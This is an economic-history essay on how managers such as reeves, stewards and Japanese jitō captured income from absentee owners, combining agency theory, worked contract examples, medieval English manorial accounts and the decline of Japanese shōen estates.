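# Absentee Owners and the Managers Who Captured Their Income

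## What can a manager take from an owner who is absent?

An absentee owner has a legal claim to a property's income but neither lives on the property nor runs it. The property may be a farm, a sugar plantation, a bank branch or a trading company, and the owner may be a lord with land in several counties, a monastery or many shareholders. Somebody else has to rent out the land, sell the produce, hire the workers and send the owner the money. "Manager" here means anyone who does such work, whether their title was reeve, bailiff, steward, factor, company servant or executive. In the Caribbean the manager was usually called an "attorney", which meant someone with legal power to run a plantation and not necessarily a lawyer.

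Edward Clarke, a barrister, owned the estate of Chipley in Somerset. He was MP for Taunton from 1690 until his death in 1710, and the work kept him in London. His wife Mary ran the estate with the help of a steward, John Spreat, who served the family for more than forty years. *John Spreat, Steward at Chipley* says that a steward's main function at the time was to increase the value of his master's estates, but that he also defended the lands, collected rents and supervised building work. Each of these duties also gave a steward a chance to take money for himself. He could report less rent than he received, or agree an inflated bill with a mason and share the excess. The Clarkes trusted Spreat, and Mary was there to see what he did, but many absentee owners had nobody on the estate except the manager.

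Still, absence was often a sensible choice. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that organisations in which some people decide and others bear the risk survive partly because both groups gain by specialising. What a manager takes therefore has to be weighed against what the owner gained by being elsewhere. The size of the estate also matters. VCH Explore reports that agents who managed large English estates for distant owners earned considerable salaries, while owners of medium estates often hired a firm because they did not need a full-time agent.

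### Agency cost

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The standard treatment, Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), counts a contract as an agency relationship if one party does a job for the other and makes some of the decisions in the other's place. It opens with a passage from Adam Smith, who in 1776 compared company directors to "the stewards of a rich man", who think attention to small matters beneath their master's dignity. Jensen and Meckling reason that if both parties look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes decide against the principal's, and usually neither can prevent this without cost.

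They divide agency cost into three parts. Monitoring is what the principal spends on keeping the agent in line, including budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as well as observation. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee his conduct, or to ensure that the principal is compensated if the agent misbehaves. For example, a steward might persuade a brother to stand surety for him, and if this costs him something, he will want it back in his salary. Residual loss is the money value of the harm the principal still suffers, despite both precautions, when the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

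"Residual loss" is easily confused with residual income, the revenue left after a property's fixed payments. Who gets the residual income depends on the contract. The owner keeps it if he employs a salaried steward, but it goes to the tenant if the owner lets the whole estate at a fixed rent.

The manager's ordinary pay is not an agency cost, since someone has to do the work. But an owner who cannot watch the manager fully or replace him easily may have to pay him more than the least he would have accepted. Economists call that excess an agency rent.

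### Diversion, gain by contract and displacement

Managers took income from absent owners in three ways. Each left different traces and required a different remedy, so a single total for agency cost leaves out differences that mattered a great deal to the people involved.

In diversion, a manager takes income in breach of his duties, through theft, false accounts or self-dealing. Gain by contract is income that a manager or leaseholder keeps lawfully because the agreed terms favour him. The same conduct can be either, depending on the terms. Private trade, in which a company's employees traded for their own profit, was diversion if the company forbade it and gain by contract if the company allowed it. In displacement, the manager takes over the property itself, through purchase, debt, court settlement or force.

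Jensen and Meckling's framework fits diversion best. It fits gain by contract less well, because a tenant who pays a low rent punctually makes no decision against his landlord's interest during the lease; the landlord lost the money when he signed it. The framework fits displacement least. Jensen and Meckling remark in a footnote that the state's police powers and courts back the contracts they describe. Where an owner cannot count on a court to uphold his title, or where the court upholds the manager's mortgage against him, he can lose the whole estate rather than part of one year's income. At a price of twenty years' income, an estate that yields 1,000 a year is worth 20,000.

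A manager can also use diverted income to displace the owner. Suppose a steward takes 200 a year for twenty years, then lends the 4,000 back to his employer on a mortgage at 5 per cent. The employer now pays him another 200 a year in interest, and the steward can claim the land if the employer stops paying.

The career of Peter Walter (c. 1663–1746) suggests how far a steward could rise by lending. Walter was steward to the Duke of Newcastle and acted for several other peers, including the Earl of Uxbridge. Townsend, in *The Old Stone Wall at Stalbridge*, describes him as an acquisitive former steward who grew rich by lending money and buying up small estates, and who became lord of the manor of Stalbridge in Dorset. He did this partly by taking up mortgages and foreclosing. Henry Fielding reputedly based Peter Pounce, the rascally steward of *Joseph Andrews* (1742), on him. But Townsend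 does not report that Walter lent to the lords he served or took their land, so his career is evidence that a steward could become a great landowner by lending, not that he displaced his employers. After his grandson Edward died in 1780, Stalbridge passed to the Pagets, the family of the Earl of Uxbridge, one of the lords Walter had served.

### One estate under four contracts

How a manager is paid largely determines which kind of loss an owner should fear. For example, an estate might yield 1,000 a year and, for simplicity, have no running costs at the start, so its gross output equals its profit.

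| Contract | What happens | Manager receives | Owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of 50, no audit | Steward diverts 200 | 250 | 750 |
| Salary of 50, audit costing 40 | Steward diverts 100 | 150 | 810 |
| 6 per cent of gross output | No extra spending | 60 | 940 |
| 6 per cent of gross output | Manager spends 300 to raise output by 200 | 72 | 828 |
| 6 per cent of profit | No extra spending | 60 | 940 |
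| 6 per cent of profit | Manager spends 300 to raise output by 200 | 54 | 846 |
| Lease at 700 for 31 years | Yield stays at 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Lease at 700 for 31 years | Yield rises to 1,500 | 800 | 700 |

An honest steward on a salary would leave the owner 950. Without an audit, the agency cost is 200, all of it residual loss. An audit reduces the agency cost to 140, of which 40 is for monitoring and 100 is what the steward still takes. Paying to stop the remaining theft can leave the owner worse off. If a second auditor could end it completely but charged another 120, the owner would keep 790, which is 20 less than the 810 he keeps with the first audit alone. Some diversion on a well-run estate therefore does not show that the owner was careless.

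A manager on commission can lose the owner money without stealing, because any outlay that increases the harvest increases his pay, whatever it costs. If he spends 300 of the owner's money and output rises by 200, his 6 per cent commission on the increase is 12. The owner is 112 worse off, having lost 100 on the outlay and paid 12 in extra commission. The manager gains only the 12, which his contract allows, and nobody on the estate keeps the other 100. A historian who counted only what the manager pocketed would therefore miss most of the owner's loss.

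Owners had a reason to accept such terms, because sacks and barrels are easy to count from a distance, whereas profit depends on costs that the manager himself reports. One safeguard is to give someone else a veto over spending. Fama and Jensen hypothesise that organisations which separate deciding from risk-bearing have different people approve and monitor decisions from those who propose and carry them out. An owner who insisted on approving every outlay above 50 could have stopped the manager from spending the 300. But if a letter takes two months each way, the planting season may be over before the answer arrives, so an owner who wants timely decisions has to leave them to the manager.

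Under a 6 percent profit share, the same outlay costs the manager 6 and the owner 94, so the manager has no reason to make it. He now gains when the owner gains, but far less. Suppose an improvement would add 200 to profit but require extra effort for which the manager would want at least 20. His share of the gain is 12, so he doesn't make the improvement. He can also still gain from theft. If he secretly diverts 100, his profit share falls by 6 and he is 94 better off. Jensen and Meckling derive the more general result that a manager who shares ownership with outside investors will choose activities that make the firm worth less than it would be if he owned all of it. The shareholders of modern companies are in the position of those investors.

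With a lease, the owner no longer needs to know the size of the harvest. The tenant pays 700 and keeps the rest, so anything he took from the estate would come out of his own income, and a term of 31 years gives him time to profit from digging ditches and building barns. But if the yield rises from 1,000 to 1,500, the tenant lawfully keeps 800 and the owner's share falls from 70 per cent to under half. If the rise comes after ten years, the tenant collects an extra 500 in each of the remaining 21, a total of 10,500, or fifteen years' rent. In Ireland the tenant in this position was often a middleman, who held land on a long lease and sublet it at a higher rent.

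How much of the 10,500 the owner has "lost" depends on why the yield went up. If grain prices doubled, he would have received most of the money under a shorter lease, but if the tenant drained a bog at his own expense, much of it might never have existed without the long lease. A lease also leaves the owner with some risk. A tenant whose land yields 600 may be unable to pay 700, and a tenant near the end of his term has little reason to spare the soil.

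Actual arrangements often mixed these forms. *Could farm managers in the middle ages be trusted?* (Gasson 2025) describes English estates of the later 14th century where auditors used fines to secure a minimum return, on the unspoken assumption that the manager could take some of the rest. The lord received less in good years, but he could monitor the manager less closely and collect arrears more easily.

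### When diversion pays

A manager who thinks only of money will divert income when

gain > chance of detection × (penalty + value of the lost post).

The value of the post to a steward is what it brings him beyond his next-best employment. If his salary is 50 a year and he could earn 40 elsewhere, the post is worth 100 to him over ten years, ignoring interest. If he takes 200 and the owner finds out, he must repay it, pay a fine of 100 and lose the post, which costs him 400 in total. One year's theft therefore pays if the chance of detection is below one half. If the owner raises the salary to 80, the post becomes worth 400, detection costs 700, and theft pays only if the chance is below about 29 per cent. The extra 30 a year may cost the owner less than the theft it prevents, which is why an owner may knowingly pay an agency rent.

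A manager who expects to go on stealing has a post worth more to him than its salary, so if he is careful he will steal little enough to keep it. Dismissal can also lose him more than that one post, because where employers deal with the same people repeatedly and exchange news, as some long-distance merchants did, the others may refuse to employ him.

An absent owner is less likely to detect fraud because he sees neither the fields nor the barn, and he depends on whoever does the counting. In the 1350s Elizabeth de Clare lived mainly in Suffolk, Essex and London but had manors in Dorset. According to Gasson, an official employed to help count the harvest on three of them colluded with other manorial officials and stole grain worth just over £8, nearly four times his annual wage. Gasson thinks the remoteness of the manors was probably significant. That is plausible, but a few detected frauds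 cannot establish how much more common fraud was in Dorset than nearer home.

Slow news also makes theft harder to detect and punish. By the time an owner learns of a shortfall, the buyer has eaten the grain, witnesses have moved away, and the manager may have left with his savings. Even an owner who proves the theft may recover nothing.

Variable harvests make theft hard to detect even when reports arrive promptly, because a bad year and a dishonest manager can produce the same figure in the accounts. Suppose an honest manager would deliver 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results scatter) of 200. If the results follow a normal curve, he will deliver 800 or less about one year in six because of weather alone, so an owner who dismissed every manager at that point would regularly dismiss honest ones. With a standard deviation of 50, a delivery of 800 would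 be almost conclusive evidence of dishonesty. Over nine independent harvests, the standard deviation of the average falls from 200 to about 67, and a steady shortfall of 200 becomes hard to blame on the weather. But the owner needs to know what the honest average was, and a manager who has run the estate from the start may be his only source for it. The owner can use neighbouring estates as a substitute, since they get the same rain.

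Robert Carpenter's medieval "Embezzlement Instructions", which Gasson summarises, advise a dishonest official to hide newborn lambs by reporting that the ewes were barren or had miscarried. They also advise him to treat the skins of sheep that died through carelessness so that the deaths look natural.

### How historians measure capture

To measure what managers captured, a historian must estimate what the owner would otherwise have received, and the available records differ for each kind of loss. Gain by contract is usually the easiest to measure, because the historian can compare the rent in the head lease with the rents the subtenants paid, or with the new rent when the lease ran out. Displacement leaves records in deeds, mortgages and lawsuits. Diversion is the hardest to measure, because the people who knew about it had strong reasons not to record it.

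Audited accounts give a minimum estimate of what managers took. Gasson reports that auditors in 14th-century England imposed about 10 to 15 fines a year on each farm manager for overspending, and he concludes that fraud, at least early in the century, was no more than sporadic and opportunistic. He acknowledges that undetected fraud is impossible to measure, but reasons that auditors who quarrelled over so many small items would probably have noticed a large theft. The fines are a poor count of dishonesty, since a manager could be fined for a bad decision as easily as for a false entry.

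A manager's fortune is another clue to what he took, though it can mislead. Contemporaries estimated that Peter Walter was worth £300,000 when he died, far more than a steward could save from his salary. But he had also lent money and bought land, and the total does not show how much came at his employers' expense.

Complaints by owners are weaker evidence than their number suggests. An absent owner usually inferred theft from low income, which has many causes. He might also blame the manager to excuse his own debts or to press for better terms, and he might call a lawful bargain robbery once prices had moved against him. Gasson also points out that auditors who portrayed farm managers as ineffective and untrustworthy were showing their loyalty to the lord and justifying their own wages. Literature made the corrupt estate official a stock character that readers could recognise even if they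 had never met one.

An owner's satisfaction is also uncertain evidence of a manager's honesty. The Reeve in Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* is secretly rich, and no auditor can catch him. He pleases his lord by lending him some of the lord's own goods, so the lord would have written no complaint.

Letters between owners and managers show more closely how both men dealt with particular rents, repairs and tenants over many years. Hainsworth's *Stewards, Lords and People* draws on more than 10,000 of them to study the stewards of later Stuart England. For the early 19th century, Beardmore's *Landowner, Tenant and Agent on the Marquis of Anglesey's Dorset and Somerset Estate* (2015) uses the correspondence between the Marquis, a Paget whose Dorset land included Stalbridge, and his agent William Castleman. Castleman was already an experienced attorney and land manager when he took the post, and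 over time the two developed what Beardmore calls "a deep and trusting business partnership". This is good evidence that not every distant owner was in conflict with his agent. The letters are weaker evidence of what Castleman cost the Marquis, since much of what the Marquis knew of the estate came from Castleman's own reports. Beardmore also cites papers that are more useful for that question: vouchers for work done, lists of rent arrears, and a reckoning of the account between the two men in June 1826.

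## Why did English medieval lords swap reeves and bailiffs for leases?

In the 13th and 14th centuries, many great English landlords settled written accounts with their farm managers every year, and thousands of these accounts survive. They describe manors, estates where peasant tenants worked most of the land and the lord kept the rest, the demesne, to farm for his own profit. *Risk and Value in Medieval Leases* (Salter, 2026) puts the demesne at typically a quarter to a third of the land. Some tenants were free, while others, called villeins, were legally unfree and owed the lord labour as well as rent.

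The bishop of Winchester, whose estate Salter studies, had about 60 properties between London and Somerset and could not live on all of them. On each manor a reeve, usually a villein, ran the farm from day to day and collected the rents. A salaried bailiff supervised a group of manors. *The Keeping of Agricultural Records in Late Medieval England* (Pribyl 2017) notes that on smaller estates a bailiff might run a manor himself. A steward toured the whole estate, and auditors examined the accounts once a year.

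An unknown author set out these duties between about 1260 and 1276 in the *Seneschaucy*, a treatise for estate managers, and he trusted none of the officials. He wanted the steward to visit two or three times a year and to have the demesne measured, so that the steward would know if the reeve claimed for more seed than the fields needed. Nobody was to skin a dead animal before an inspection, because a shepherd could sell the carcass and hand in the skin as proof of a natural death. No official was to buy the produce he was supposed to sell for his lord. The steward had to answer to the auditors, who were also to hear complaints against him or the reeve from any tenant, free or unfree.

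The same author recommended replacing a reeve after one year unless he proved honest and profitable. Some lords kept a useful man much longer. At Cuxham in Oxfordshire, the fellows of Merton College kept Robert Oldman as reeve for 38 years, until he died in 1349.

### A year's account at Morden

Manorial accounts took a form that the University of Nottingham calls "charge and discharge". The charge was everything the reeve had to answer for, and the discharge was everything he had spent or handed over. If the charge was larger, he owed the difference. Accounts normally ran from one Michaelmas (29 September) to the next. The reeve had to account for grain, livestock and labour services as well as money. The clerk recorded the money on the front of a parchment roll and the rest on the back.

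Robert ate Rith was reeve of Westminster Abbey's manor of Morden in Surrey. Merton Historical Society (2017) has translated his account for the 43 weeks to 1 August 1352. The totals under its headings, some combined here, are given below (a pound was 20 shillings, and a shilling was 12 pence).

| Charge | Amount | Discharge | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' rents | £4 4s 9½d | Corn bought | £5 5s 0½d |
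| Wool, skins and a hide | £1 15s 3d | Ploughs, carts, mill and sheepfold | £2 3s 10d |
| Rent of the watermill | £1 10s 0d | Rents paid out or not collected | 19s 5d |
| Livestock sold | £1 1s 6d | Livestock and small purchases | 19s 3d |
| Oats, pasture and other small items | 16s 10d | Servants' wages | 17s 6d |
| Profits of the manor court | 12s 5d | Threshing and winnowing | 17s 4¼d |
| Charged at the audit | 2s 1d | Carriage, officials' visits and other costs | 12s 6d |
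| **Total** | **£10 2s 10½d** | **Total** | **£11 14s 10¾d** |

Robert had spent 32s 0¼d more than he received, so the abbey owed him money. This was not the manor's loss for the year, since the harvest costs went into the next account and the grain he sent to Westminster appears only on the back of the roll. The charge included every rent due, whether or not anyone had paid it, so Robert had to claim back the rent of holdings without a tenant. Morden still had several of these three years after the Black Death. He also deducted 2s from his own rent as a reward for serving as reeve.

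The auditors went through Robert's expenses item by item. They accepted 3s for shoeing the cart horses because iron was expensive that year, but they allowed only 4s of the 5s he claimed for iron and 15d of the 18d he claimed for three days' roofing. He had also paid a 4s bribe to royal purveyors, who could requisition corn, to leave the manor's corn alone until Christmas, and the auditors allowed 3s 6d of it. Ten such cuts came to nearly 7s, about 3 per cent of what he had claimed.

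The auditors also rejected part of Robert's explanation of where the oats had gone. They treated 5 bushels as if he had bought them at 5d a bushel, and added 2s 1d to his charge as a "sale at the audit". He had sold oats to a royal official that year for only 4d a bushel.

Auditors judged a harvest by comparing it with the seed sown. Notes in the margin of Robert's account give the wheat crop as twice the seed plus 3 quarters (a quarter was 8 bushels), and the oats as the seed plus 7½ bushels. The historian Bruce Campbell built the Medieval Crop Yields Database from similar entries for many manors. Another 13th-century treatise, the anonymous *Husbandry*, says that wheat should return five times the seed and oats four times. Suppose a reeve sowed 10 quarters of wheat and reported a harvest of 44. An auditor who insisted on a fivefold return would charge him the market price for the 6 missing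 quarters, whether he had stolen them or hail had destroyed them. The reeve would then be insuring his lord against bad weather, much as a tenant on a fixed rent does.

Walter of Henley, who wrote the most widely read of these treatises as a father's advice to his son, warned that even a threefold return on wheat could lose money. He reckoned the cost of an acre, from ploughing to carting, at 3s 1½d. At that return, two bushels of seed produced six, worth 3s, so the lord lost 1½d before counting anything for the land.

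### What the auditors caught

Some reeves certainly stole. Besides the grain theft on Elizabeth de Clare's Dorset manors, Gasson describes an accusation at Wyke Regis, in the same region, that the farm manager and his wife had taken grain from the workers who threshed it. But most of the sums that auditors recovered could have had other causes. The Morden account for 1345–46 (translated by Merton Historical Society, 2017) opens with 52s 1d that the previous reeve still owed, perhaps because tenants had not paid him. In 1357–58 the "sales at the audit" at Morden came to 35s 2d, about 7 per cent of receipts and arrears together, according to another Merton Historical Society translation (2017). That is far more than Robert's 2s 1d, but stricter auditors or a worse harvest could explain the difference as easily as a less honest reeve.

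Good management could produce a poor yield. Stone argues in *Decision-Making in Medieval Agriculture* that the men who ran medieval farms made decisions as rationally as modern farmers do. In his work on Wisbech Barton, a manor of the bishop of Ely, he found that reeves put more labour into the crops when grain prices were high and less when they were low. A reeve who saved on weeding in a year of low prices would harvest less but might still have made his lord money. An auditor with a fixed target would have charged him for the shortfall anyway.

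A villein who stole also risked a great deal, because his house, land and family were on the manor and the lord could seize his goods. His neighbours watched him too, and some of them lost out when he stole. In *Monitoring demesne managers through the manor court*, Briggs studies how lords used their local courts to control reeves and bailiffs before and after the Black Death.

Chaucer's Reeve escapes all these checks. *The portraits of the Reeve and the Cook* (Spearing and Spearing) prints the lines in which he has rendered the accounts since his lord was twenty and can tell from drought and rain what his seed will yield. This is a shrewd account of how a reeve might defeat an audit, because a harvest target is of little use to an auditor who knows less than the reeve about the season. But it is weak evidence of how often reeves did so, because Chaucer was writing satire. Stone (2014), in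 *The Reeve*, finds him commenting on the social trends of his day "in a reactionary way". A villein who had grown rich was a good target for such satire whether or not he had stolen anything.

### Why lords took their manors back around 1200

For most of the 12th century great lords had let their manors at fixed rents, called "farms", to tenants called "farmers". *The English Inflation of 1180-1220* (Harvey 1973) cites tables showing that corn and livestock doubled or trebled in price over those forty years. Under a fixed rent the farmer kept the increase, and from around 1200 lords began to end the leases and put in reeves. Pribyl writes that by 1330 grain cost four or five times as much as in 1180, while wages caught up only in the 1330s, because a growing population supplied plenty of workers. A lord who sold his own corn and hired his own labour gained from both the higher prices and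 the lagging wages.

The Winchester pipe rolls, the bishopric's collected yearly accounts, begin at this time. The earliest surviving roll covers 1208–09. Rymill (2014) thinks Peter des Roches, bishop from 1205, probably ordered them, since he was familiar with the king's audit rolls. Lords who employed reeves needed such records, unlike earlier lords who had lived on fixed rents.

Direct management also let a lord keep the gains from improving his land. The bishop took over North Waltham in Hampshire after the previous tenant died. Hare (2020), in *Hampshire Agriculture in the Middle Ages*, finds about 40 oxen there in 1211 and 23 a year later, with oats on 70 per cent of the sown land. He concludes that the bishop was ploughing up new ground.

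Harvey's explanation of the change dominated the field from the mid-1970s to the late 1990s, but according to *The English Economy in the Age of Magna Carta*, interpretations are now in flux. Lords replaced tenants, who handled none of the lord's harvest, with managers who could embezzle it. If Harvey is broadly right, the honesty of reeves had little to do with this choice, because lords expected to gain more from higher prices than the reeves would steal.

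### Dishonest managers or cheap corn?

Most great landlords went back to leasing between about 1380 and 1420. According to Munro's *The Late Medieval Decline of English Demesne Agriculture* (2012), Westminster Abbey switched in about 1390, Ramsey Abbey in the 1390s and the bishop of Worcester's estate in 1395. Others took longer. The archbishops of Canterbury farmed Otford directly until 1444, according to Du Boulay's *Late-Continued Demesne Farming at Otford*, and Hare finds that the bishop of Winchester was still directly farming 18 of his 23 Hampshire manors in 1419–22.

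The leases came thirty years after the Black Death of 1348–49, although the plague might have been expected to make grain cheap and labour expensive immediately. Munro's price index, in which the average for 1451–75 is 100, helps to explain the delay. Grain stood at 131 in 1351–55 and 150 in 1366–70, so direct farming could still be profitable. Grain prices then fell to 96 in 1376–80 and, after several recoveries, stood at 95 in 1421–25. Munro attributes the fall to a shortage of coin across Europe. Wages did not fall with prices. Carpenters on Winchester manors commonly earned 4d a day from the 1360s to the 1390s, although a statute of 1351 had set the rate at 3d.

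An example shows how falling corn prices changed the value of employing a reeve. Suppose a demesne sells corn for 100 in the late 1360s, spends 60 on growing it, and loses another 10 to the reeve's thefts and the cost of watching him. The lord keeps 30. If corn prices fall by 37 per cent, as Munro's index did between 1366–70 and 1421–25, and his other figures stay the same, he receives 63 and loses 7. With an honest reeve who needed no watching, he would still make only 3. The fall in prices alone would remove nearly all of the profit, and dishonesty would turn the small remainder into a loss.

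Dishonesty alone poorly explains when lords turned to leases. The *Seneschaucy* described reeves' and shepherds' tricks a century before the great wave of leasing, and lords went on employing both. The order of leasing also counts against it. Dyer's *A Suffolk farmer in the fifteenth century* reports that lords tended to lease arable first and pasture later. At North Waltham the bishop leased the arable in 1425 but kept the sheep much longer. Sheep were easy to steal, and writers on fraud paid them close attention, so a lord whose main worry was theft should have been keen to lease them. But lords had an economic reason to keep sheep, because wool prices fell by 21 per cent between 1366–70 and 1421–25 while grain prices fell by 37 per cent, and sheep needed fewer hired workers.

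The cost of relying on managers helps explain why tenants were willing to pay rent. A tenant could make a profit only if he got more from the land than the lord had, or spent less on it. Salter cites studies suggesting that peasant farms were about 10 per cent more productive than lords' large farms, and a peasant family often had labour to spare. A tenant who ran the farm himself also avoided the cost of auditing a reeve and the losses from a reeve's thefts.

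### When the reeve became the tenant

At Crawley in Hampshire the reeve himself took the first lease. In 1407–08 William Cuppere agreed to deliver 60 quarters of wheat a year for 12 years, or 50 if the price rose above 6s 8d a quarter, with similar terms for barley and oats. The bishop went on paying for the ploughs and the harvest, and Salter infers that Cuppere could keep any grain above the agreed amounts. Those amounts were high compared with earlier recorded harvests. Salter found that wheat would have reached its target in 3 years out of 13, barley in 2 out of 14 and oats in 1 out of 14. The auditors charged Cuppere for each shortfall as a sale at the audit. The lease ended after seven years, when he owed £10 8s 6d.

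Salter says that nobody can know what Cuppere expected. He may have known that harvests were larger than recorded, because reeves had been hiding grain. If so, he should have been able to meet the terms. His growing debts suggest that reeves at Crawley had not been hiding grain on a large scale, though he could have gone on hiding it himself if he never meant to pay his arrears.

The bishop then farmed Crawley directly for another 35 years, and the grain largely lost money, according to Salter's reconstruction. In 1449 Will Sely, who had also been reeve, leased the demesne for £6 13s 4d a year in cash and paid the costs of cultivation himself, while the bishop kept the sheep.

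Salter finds that the tenant had the same name as a former reeve in 12 of the first leases on the Winchester estate. This may understate how many reeves became tenants, since he counted only identical names on the same manor. Dyer reports that most of the new farmers across England were peasants, and the rest included gentry, merchants, craftsmen and clergy. A "significant minority" had been reeves or bailiffs.

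A bailiff who leased the land he managed might have used what he knew to get it cheaply, but Robert Parman, whose career Dyer reconstructs, did not obviously do so. Parman was born a serf of the abbey of Bury St Edmunds, gained his freedom in 1435 and was bailiff of its manor of Chevington, in Suffolk, by 1437. Sales of produce from the demesne brought in £15 11s 11d in 1437–38, but wages, harvesting, threshing, repairs and new livestock cost more than that. The abbot also received some corn and wool. An earlier tenant, Robert Preston, had paid £8 6s 8d a year, and in 1443 Parman agreed to a rent of £10 and 96 doves. The abbot had years of accounts to use in bargaining, so he did not have to rely on Parman alone to know what the land could yield.

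The abbot had previously controlled the manor through audits, and he now tried to do so through the terms of the lease. He supplied 120 ewes, 20 cows, horses and ploughs, which Parman had to return or replace when the lease ended. Parman also had to put all the manor's manure on the demesne and sign a bond for £40, equal to four years' rent. But the abbot also made Parman reeve, with a wage of 13s 4d, so there was no separate reeve to watch him. Parman kept the lease long after its first seven years and was paying £11 by 1460. He also bought or rented other holdings, and by the mid-1470s he had more than 300 acres.

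Salter's wider sample suggests that the bishop of Winchester usually received more from a lease than the land had earned him before. In exchange, he gave up any rise in profits during the lease, and in practice he often lost the ability to take the land back. The estate ended a lease and returned to direct management 18 times, but never after 1433 and never when a manor had been leased for more than nine years. First leases ran for 6, 9 or 12 years, while some renewals ran for 20 or 40. Landlords also lost much of their information, since few detailed accounts survive from after about 1430 except for home farms. At Crawley, the rent stayed at £6 13s 4d for more than seventy years. From 1465 the tenants there were John and then Henry Cuppere, probably relatives of the reeve who had failed to deliver the bishop's wheat.

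## How did Japan's absentee estate holders lose their land to stewards?

From the 11th century to the 16th, nobles, temples and shrines in Kyoto and Nara drew much of their income from estates called shōen, many of them in distant provinces. These proprietors gradually lost the land itself, much of it to military stewards called jitō, whereas English lords who leased out their manors kept their title. Three chapters of *The Cambridge History of Japan* (Yamamura 1990) cover the stewards and the courts (Jeffrey Mass), the estates (Ōyama Kyōhei) and the estates' decline (Nagahara Keiji).

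Many estates began with a local landholder who had cleared new fields and feared that provincial officials would tax or confiscate them. He "commended" the land, which meant giving the title to a noble or a temple in the capital. The new proprietor used his influence to keep the officials out, took a share of the harvest and usually appointed the landholder as manager. Adolphson and Ramseyer (2007) describe the temples as competing to sell protection that governments provided only haphazardly. The temples settled disputes within an estate and defended it against outsiders.

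A proprietor often gave part of his share to a still more powerful patron, such as the imperial family. Each share was a *shiki*, a right to a stated part of the estate's income, and its holder could sell, divide or bequeath it. The Konoe, a great noble family, held at least 154 estates in the 13th century, from the north of the main island to the south of Kyushu. Nagahara points out that such proprietors had no armies, so they depended on local managers and on the courts.

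### A steward the owner could not dismiss

Minamoto Yoritomo, who won the civil war of 1180–85, founded a military government, or shogunate, at Kamakura in eastern Japan. In 1185 the imperial court allowed him to appoint his vassals as jitō (stewards) on land taken from the losing side. The largest wave of appointments came after 1221, when the retired emperor Gotoba went to war with Kamakura and lost within a month. The shogunate gave its eastern followers the posts of the western managers who had fought for him. A chronicle says that Kamakura confiscated 3,000 estates, which Mass thinks is probably an exaggeration. He cites research that documents 129 of the new appointments.

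A jitō had to keep the peace and see that the proprietor received his dues. He normally took over the rights of the manager he replaced. Where those were very small, he got a standard allowance of one-eleventh of the land and a surcharge of 5 *shō* of rice on each *tan* of the rest. (Ten *tan* made a *chō*, a little over a hectare, and 100 *shō* made a *koku*.) On an estate with 110 *chō* of rice fields, he would have 10 *chō* and collect 50 *koku* from the other 100. At a common rate of 30 *shō* per *tan*, the peasants on those 100 *chō* would pay the proprietor 300 *koku*.

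A jitō was an armed vassal of the Kamakura shogunate, so the proprietor could not dismiss him or discipline him in any other way. The proprietor could only complain to the shogunate. An English lord, by contrast, could seize the goods of a villein reeve who cheated him.

Many jitō soon wanted more than their allowance. At Kunitomi, on the Japan Sea coast, the jitō took over the houses of peasants who had run away and added their fields to his own holding. Peasants on such land owed their labour to him instead of the proprietor, so he gained workers at the proprietor's expense whenever a family fled. In 1207 the shogunate ordered him to share abandoned land equally with the proprietor. At Sasakibe, an estate of the Matsuo Shrine in Kyoto, arrears of more than 300 *koku* built up over 17 years. The jitō, also an absentee, had not known about them, according to Ōyama Kyōhei, because he had left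 the work to a deputy.

### Why the courts slowed the loss but did not stop it

Kamakura took complaints against its own vassals seriously. The two sides exchanged written accusations and replies, and the judges trusted documents more than witnesses. From the late 1220s the court also brought some opponents face to face. In one suit of 1244 its investigators questioned at least twenty local people, and by 1255 it had issued seven summonses in another. A ruling gave the proprietor a written statement of what the jitō could and could not do, which he could produce in the next dispute. Powerful warriors fought these disputes in court, which Mass regards as one of the shogunate's most lasting achievements.

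But most rulings only ordered the jitō to meet his obligations. A proprietor in Kyoto knew when his rice had not arrived, yet the jitō usually kept his post, and the penalty was often an order to pay what he already owed. A jitō who withheld 10 *koku* a year for ten years and then had to hand over 100 had in effect received an interest-free loan. If the proprietor gave up the arrears to get a settlement, the jitō kept all 100.

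Something like this happened at Torikai, a small estate on the Inland Sea. In 1278 its jitō and the chief priest of the local shrine agreed to a 27-article settlement. The jitō had to stop interfering with the proprietor's storehouse and give up his claim to appoint the shrine's priests. In return, he no longer had to answer for his past offences, including withholding 310 *koku* of rice.

Kamakura was willing to dismiss jitō in extreme cases and could have dismissed more, but Mass thinks it could not risk being too harsh with too many of its own men. It also had to learn each estate's customs before it could judge a case, and a jitō who lost a dispute over fishing could start another over firewood.

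The court records probably make the jitō look somewhat worse than they were. Most record complaints by proprietors, some of whom brought false charges, and Kamakura had no power to punish proprietors.

The power to dismiss stewards would not have been enough by itself to protect absentee owners. At Kuroda, the Tōdaiji temple in Nara had its own manager, Ōe Kiyosada, who recruited warriors and seized control of the dues in the early 14th century. The shogunate's deputies in Kyoto exiled him at the temple's request. The temple could not run the estate without the Ōe family, so it gave his post to a relative, who also ignored its orders. It then turned to Kiyosada's son, but Kiyosada came back from exile and joined him. When the temple asked local vassals of the shogunate for help, they conspired with the family. After a second round of exiles, the leaders returned again and withheld about 3,000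 *koku*. The temple's persistence did stop the family from taking complete control of the estate.

### Contracts and divisions

Proprietors who tired of suing could offer the jitō a contract called an *ukesho*. The jitō took over all administration of the estate and promised a fixed delivery every year, whatever the harvest. The proprietor often agreed to keep his own agents out, which left him with nobody on the estate to tell him what the land produced. The contract resembled an English lease, except that the proprietor had to make terms with the jitō already there and could not look for another tenant, as an English lord could.

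A jitō could gain enormously from a contract with the proprietor. At Tomita, in central Japan, the jitō's income in 1282 was about 1,249 *koku* of rice and 1,597 *kan* in cash (a *kan* was 1,000 coins). Under a contract renewed in 1327, the proprietor in Kyoto was to receive 110 *kan*, about 7% of the jitō's cash income in 1282. The figures are 45 years apart, and Tomita is an extreme case because the estate had unusually close ties to the Hōjō, the family that controlled the shogunate.

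Shimizu argues in *Jito-ukesho Policy of the Kamakura Shogunate and the Manor System* that the early contracts of this kind were part of an effort to rebuild the estates after the civil war, rather than surrenders. Kamakura encouraged jitō to cultivate wasteland in the east, where it had special authority. A proprietor who accepted a low fixed payment from ruined land may at first have received more than he would have without the jitō, but he lost out as the fields recovered and the payment stayed the same.

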